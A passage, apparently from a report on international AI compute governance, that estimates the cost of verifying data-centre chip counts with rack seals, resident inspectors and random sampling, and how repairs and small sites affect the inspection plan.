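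Seals can make repeated counts much cheaper. Inspectors could check and seal each rack when the owner installs it, before it does any work. At two minutes per rack, one inspector could later examine every seal at the site in six working days for about $8,000, the price of three physical checks. If the seals are reliable, nobody has to open a rack just to see whether a chip is still there. If inspectors are only 90% sure that the owner can't forge a seal, they can treat the seals like a remote check with an r of 90% and add 69 physical checks.

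Repairs will keep breaking the seals. At the two chip failure rates used earlier, 0.45% and 5% a year, a site of 100,000 chips would need 450 to 5,000 replacements a year. Someone would have to watch each repair and reseal the rack, which could keep a resident inspector busy. A site of 1,000 chips would need about 5 to 50 repairs a year, too few to justify a resident inspector. The owner could film the repairs instead, or inspectors could sample chips there rather than rely on seals.

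An agreement could therefore use complete counts, seals and resident inspectors at the largest data centres and random sampling elsewhere. Both parts would need the same threshold, since a cheater would take chips from the less protected sites. With 100,000 chips at small sites and a threshold of 1,000, inspectors would still need 298 checks there, however good the monitoring was at the large ones.
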